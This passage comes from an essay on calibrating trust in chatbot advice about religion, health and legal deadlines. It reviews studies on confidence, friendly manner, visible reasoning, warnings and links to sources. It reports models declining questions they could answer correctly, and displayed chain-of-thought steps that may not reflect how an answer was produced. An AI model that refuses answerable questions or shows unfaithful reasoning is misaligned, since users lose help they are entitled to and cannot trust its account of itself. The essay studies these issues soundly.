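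Telling the chatbot that she is Catholic helps Joan learn what the Church teaches, but not what God wants. If the chatbot tells Catholics that God wants ashes kept together and tells Hindus that God wants them in the river, Joan would have received the Catholic answer whether or not it was true, so receiving it shouldn't change her mind at all. A priest would also have given her the Catholic answer either way, but on Zagzebski's account, she trusts him because she trusts a community she has reason to admire. The chatbot belongs to no such community, and its training text comes from many communities that she may have no reason to trust. It can pass on her Church's testimony if it shows which claims come from the Church, but it can't add its own support to those claims.

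A machine trained on every tradition might well describe religions more fairly than a person brought up in one. But to judge between them it would need a standard, and religions disagree partly about what that standard should be. Many also hold that people come to understand their teaching through prayer, practice or grace as well as reading, though non-believers may suspect that this is a convenient way to avoid criticism. Either way, Joan can assess the chatbot's arguments for or against God's existence on their merits, and it doesn't matter much who produced them.

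### How much do people trust religious AI?

In 2023, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues published three studies of robot preachers. Visitors to a Buddhist temple in Kyoto found a robot preacher less credible than a human one and donated less after hearing it. The two audiences may have differed, since visitors chose when to come, but the researchers got similar results at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where they randomly assigned people to a robot or a human. In an online experiment, American Christians found a sermon less credible when told that an AI had written it, partly because they thought an AI was less able to think and feel.

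In 2024, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne installed an AI avatar of Jesus in its confessional for two months. About 1,000 people talked to it, and around two-thirds of the roughly 230 who gave feedback described a spiritual experience. People who enjoyed the conversation may have been more likely to give feedback, and the visitors had all chosen to talk to an artificial Jesus. Their spiritual experiences also aren't evidence that the avatar's theology was right.

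In a November 2025 survey of 1,514 US adults, 30% of all respondents and 34% of practising Christians agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Sixty per cent of practising Christians disagreed, which fits Jackson and colleagues' finding that people generally find machines less credible in a religious role. Barna, an American company that researches religion, reported the results in *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), which it produced with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches.

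Agreement doesn't necessarily mean high trust, because someone who trusts neither AI nor pastors could agree. This may explain some of the answers from non-Christians, 27% of whom agreed, according to Christianity Daily. It is less likely to explain the answers from practising Christians, since 48% of them told Barna they would completely or somewhat trust AI with growing spiritually. Only 12% of the 442 Protestant pastors in a separate survey said the same.

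Many people who trust AI also worry about it. In the same survey, 83% of practising Christians were concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture. Since 34% rated its advice as highly as a pastor's, at least 17%, or half of that group, must have held both views. The survey doesn't show why. They may think that pastors misinterpret scripture too, or that advice on prayer can be good even if the source sometimes gets a verse wrong.

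It also doesn't show how many people act on the advice. Barna found that practising Christians mostly use AI for everyday tasks, with scripture and spiritual guidance ranking much lower. Still, about four in ten told Barna that AI has helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. People may also encounter AI's advice in church, as Christianity Daily reports that more than 41% of the pastors use it for Bible study or preparing sermons. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* describes another survey, in which about 65% of church leaders worried that AI could displace their spiritual guidance.

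These surveys are almost entirely about American Christians, so they don't show how far a Hindu in India or a Muslim in Indonesia trusts a chatbot. Jackson and colleagues' temple studies concern robot sermons rather than private advice. None of this research measured whether people trusted accurate religious answers more than inaccurate ones.

### What would justify relying on it?

If Joan wants to know what the Catholic Church teaches about ashes, she should name the Church in her question, ask the AI for the official text and its date, and read the text herself, as she would read the statute on her eviction deadline. If a tradition has several schools, the user also has to name hers, and it helps to ask whether scholars within it disagree. A believer and an atheist can agree about what a religion teaches without agreeing that it is true, so they should judge this kind of reliance on AI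 in the same way.

Applying the teaching is closer to getting legal advice. Joan can use the chatbot to find exceptions and to work out what to tell her priest, as long as she gives it the relevant facts. An atheist would judge the chatbot only by how well it predicts what a good priest would say, but Joan may also need the Church's permission. Some people can't safely ask their clergy, such as a teenager who expects her congregation to reject her if she admits to doubts. A chatbot may be the teenager's best source, and she can reasonably use it to learn that her tradition contains more than one view, though it doesn't have a priest's authority.

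Joan isn't justified in believing that God wants something merely because a chatbot told her so. Many Catholics would say she should rely on scripture, the Church and her informed conscience. An atheist would say these aren't good reasons either. But neither the Catholics nor the atheist have been given a reason to accept the chatbot's word.

Better evidence could change some of these judgments. Scholars from each religion could mark answers from current chatbots and ordinary clergy without knowing which were which. Researchers could also give 100 real cases to several muftis and a chatbot to test how well it applies a teaching. If the chatbot agreed with each mufti about as often as any two muftis agreed with each other, say on 70 cases, that should impress people who consult a mufti for his expertise. It would matter less to people who think that only a qualified human may give a fatwa,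 though some of them might accept the chatbot's answers if a recognised institution reviewed them and took responsibility. Alinat-Abed's *Between the Visible Text and the Hidden Intention* describes a project on this tension between accuracy and moral authority, focusing on Arab society in Israel.

No test of this kind could show that a chatbot knows what God wants, because it could report Catholic teaching without error and Catholicism could still be false. An atheist would first need evidence that the religion is true, and that evidence would support the advice of Joan's priest just as much as the chatbot's.

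## Why trust departs from accuracy and what brings it back

A chatbot's good record on symptoms, statutes or scripture protects Joan only if she trusts it more when it is more likely to be right. All four views require this. If she wants a better source, she has to be able to recognise one, and if she treats the answer as evidence, she has to give it roughly the right weight. A developer's warnings don't help if she ignores them. Even if she refuses to defer to the chatbot about her guilt, she may still rely on it for the facts, where the same requirement applies.

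### Confidence that doesn't reach the user

LLMs assign a probability to each possible answer, which gives some information about when they are likely to be wrong. Chatbots don't normally display these probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information users can work out from the text. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

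In the first experiment, 122 people each read answers to 40 questions, with the model's usual explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came from three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 59% or 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about their errors that people mostly did not get from the models' explanations. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

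In the second experiment, 179 other people read answers that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. They trusted an answer more if it sounded surer or was longer, but the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Trusting answers for these reasons makes more sense when they come from people because, as Magnus observed, people usually acquire an expert style along with the knowledge.

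### A friendly manner

*Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar's experiment with 477 adults, tested whether a conversational manner makes people more willing to believe false information. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper's report on the study, describes the set-up. Participants thought they were testing a new health assistant called Aida, but they were all following the same script, which included false health claims. Only one of Aida's two versions greeted them, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing.

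People trusted the chatty version more, though they didn't think it was more accurate or objective. They were less inclined to see it as cold and mechanical, which partly explained the extra trust. Joan may well want warmth when she asks about her father, but if the chatbot is equally warm when she asks about aspirin, she can't use that warmth to judge its advice about aspirin.

### Visible reasoning

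Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which engineers call chain of thought, and some chatbots display these steps or a summary of them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that displaying the steps encourages people to defer to the chatbot. The steps make it look as if it thinks, and people who also believe it is better informed than they are may then let it judge for them. Lack and colleagues want to discourage asking models to give users reasons.

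The paper argues for this claim but doesn't test it, and it says that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. Its other main point, which Marchal and colleagues also make, is that the displayed steps may not match the process that produced the answer.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tests part of the argument with an experiment in which people judged whether an AI's answers were right. Those who saw its full reasoning accepted 64.5% of the answers, and 41.9% of the ones they accepted were wrong. Those who saw a summary accepted 58.5%, of which 43.6% were wrong. Out of 100 answers, that is about 27 wrong ones accepted with the full reasoning and 26 with the summary. Accepted answers were least often wrong when people saw points for and against each answer. These percentages depend partly on how often the AI was wrong, so they don't predict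 how often Joan's chatbot would mislead her.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in the model's reasoning. People's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. If Joan already thinks her deadline is 13 March, she will probably find an argument for 13 March convincing even if it misreads her notice. These results support the worry that people accept bad reasoning, but they don't show that people accept it because the chatbot seems human.

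### Distrust of AI and distrust of people

People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Landrum and colleagues (2026) found that people generally see AI-generated health advice as competent but still consider clinicians more credible. In *People trust human nurses more than AI*, Dolan (2026) reports that whether the advice matched people's intuitions often mattered more than whether it came from a nurse or an AI. People who need surprising advice may therefore reject it, whoever gives it.

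It is sometimes right to trust AI advice less. If nurses are right 90% of the time and chatbots 85%, Joan should trust the same sentence slightly less when it is labeled as a chatbot's. But if she rejected half of the chatbot's answers at random, then out of every 100 answers she would reject about 42 right ones to avoid about 8 wrong ones.

What people say about AI also poorly predicts whether they follow it, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery showed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), LLMs that gave both helpful and unhelpful advice persuaded people more often than helpful humans did.

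Some people may turn to AI because they distrust the alternatives. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian students whether they would consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in each of 30 situations. The students chose adults 35% of the time and AI chatbots 28%. In a group of nine mostly factual situations, they chose AI 74% of the time. When the researchers modelled three situations in which AI was the favourite, they found that students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose it.

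The title claims more than the study can show. Given one student who chose AI and one who didn't, the models correctly identified which was which only about 54% to 63% of the time. The students also answered everything in one session, so liking AI may have led them to trust others less, rather than the other way round. Still, Landrum and colleagues also suggest that people sceptical of medical authority may look more favourably on AI advice. Someone whose doctor dismissed her symptoms may have good reason to look elsewhere, but the doctor's failure isn't evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

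### Stated uncertainty and refusals

A remedy that makes people warier of every answer will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. To reduce both, it has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which has long been difficult. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments, mostly from before the current generation of chatbots. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the people, adding a person tended to make the results worse, as we would expect from the argument from track record.

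The most obvious remedy is for the chatbot to say how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment using only the answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. For these answers, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that stated uncertainty could reduce both kinds of error, but nobody in the experiment used a chatbot designed to match its wording to its confidence.

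People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve either. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Across these experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Joan is better off than they were, because if the chatbot sounds unsure about her deadline, she can call the court office.

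*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo and colleagues, 2024) counted the two errors separately. Its 400 participants answered difficult questions from an American law school entrance exam, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and then answered again. The table covers cases in which their first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
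|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 29% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 48% | 38% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 42% | 37% |

Highlighting the words to which the model had given a low probability made people follow wrong advice less often. They also seem to have rejected correct advice more often, although that change wasn't statistically significant. Leaving people to work out the answer for themselves had much the same effect. A low probability for a word may only mean that the model could have phrased the sentence differently, so highlighting it can cast doubt on a correct answer.

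A chatbot can also decline to answer, which keeps the user from believing a wrong answer but may deprive her of a right one. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models declined far more often when "Unknown" was one of the options. Without that option, they correctly answered most of the questions they had declined.

Suppose a chatbot that would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly declines to answer 20 of them, including 12 it would have got right. Its accuracy on the rest rises to 85%, but Joan loses 12 right answers. That may be a good exchange if she takes those 20 questions to a nurse, and a bad one if she takes them to a second chatbot that guesses.

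### Warnings and first guesses

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, only the reminder to verify reduced both errors. Neither reduction was clearly significant by itself, but together they significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. On a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, the reminder did not significantly improve that balance. Because the experiment tested three remedies on two tasks with several measures, one good result could be due to chance.

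*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it cites, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the specific false claims they read.

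Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three areas. A warning that "this chatbot often miscounts deadlines when a notice comes by post" would be more useful to Joan than a reminder that it can be wrong. But somebody has to find the weakness first and update the warning when the model changes.

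One of several ways to make users think first is to have them answer before they see the AI's answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which found that such measures can reduce over-reliance. But a first guess isn't enough to prevent it. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment made one, and those who saw the ordinary advice still followed more than half of the wrong advice. Because everyone guessed first, the experiment can't show whether guessing helped, or whether it made people cling to their own wrong answers.

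The value of a guess also depends on what the user knows. Before asking about her headache, Joan could write down which symptoms worry her and what she would do without advice. She would then notice if the chatbot's reply ignored one of those symptoms. But guessing her eviction deadline would tell her very little.

### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations and sources together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, along with answers from an imaginary LLM, Theta, that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

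| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, so they reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. But three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory, and people did better with these than with the consistent ones. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half.

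Links reduced agreement with wrong answers and, if anything, increased it with right ones. This is the best evidence here for a remedy that reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, but the benefit is modest. If Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had kept the same habits, 81% of the answers they accepted with links would have been right, compared with 77% of those they accepted without links or explanations and 80% if they had accepted every answer. The task was unusually hard because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers look plausible.

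The links in this experiment also led to real, relevant and generally accurate pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do. Even so, people clicked a link in only 22% to 28% of Theta's replies that included one. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1% of people shown Google's AI summaries clicked through to check them. That is a large difference, though many of those searches were probably about trivial matters.

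It is also hard to persuade people to check AI answers. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting people to verify didn't make them more likely to do so, and that credible sources made them less likely to.

Liao and Sundar offered some participants a button for checking Aida's claims. A button that didn't work hardly affected trust. Half of the 122 people who were free to use a working button did so. People who checked the information, by choice or because they had to, found it much less credible. But all the claims they could check were false, so the experiment didn't test whether checking would increase trust in true ones.

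### Feedback on past answers

People usually learn how far to trust a machine by seeing how often it is right. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner finds out every time she does the laundry. Joan rarely gets this kind of regular feedback on her chatbot's advice, and she may never get any on what it says about her guilt.

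In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, feedback affected reliance less than one would hope. Reliance fell to a level not significantly above chance (21%) only when people were already very confident in their own answer and had learned that the model was consistently unhelpful. Without feedback, models changed people's minds 89% of the time in an experiment where people had little confidence in their first answer, and 44% of the time in one where they were highly confident. Joan asks the chatbot about deadlines because she isn't confident, so she is likely to accept its answer even when it is wrong.

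Feedback about a whole model is most useful for choosing between models or abandoning a bad one. Joan can't tell from a model's overall accuracy which of its answers to doubt, so separate results for deadlines, symptoms and religious rulings would help her more.

### Right answers accepted for bad reasons

Suppose the chatbot gives Joan the right deadline, and she believes it because the reply was long and friendly and included reasoning. She would have believed the wrong date just as readily. Philosophers distinguish between having good grounds for a belief and basing the belief on them. Joan may have read that this chatbot does well on deadlines in her area, which would give her good grounds, but if that isn't why she believes the date, her belief isn't based on them.

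For those who think a superior track record is enough, the answer depends on how they describe what she did. Her method can be described as either believing this chatbot about deadlines, which may be reliable, or believing anyone who writes at length, which is not. The second description seems more accurate if she would have trusted a bad chatbot with the same style. Zagzebski's version gives a clearer answer, because liking the chatbot's manner isn't a conscientious judgment of its reliability.

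On the total-evidence view, the length of a reply matters only if long replies are right more often than short ones. If they aren't, Joan was wrong to give length any weight. Her reliance could still be warranted if she also believed the date because of her other evidence, and that evidence was strong enough by itself. She can check this by asking whether she would still believe the date if the chatbot had given it in a single blunt sentence.

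People who want a source to be accountable would put some of the blame on the chatbot's developer. If the developer trained it to sound equally sure of everything, Joan's reliance may be unwarranted without being her fault. This is close to what Karnatak and colleagues call misinformed deference, and the developer is in a better position than Joan to fix it.

Her guilt is different, because better calibrated trust wouldn't give her what Hills calls understanding. She lacks it whether she accepts that she wasn't to blame because the chatbot was kind or because it has an excellent track record.
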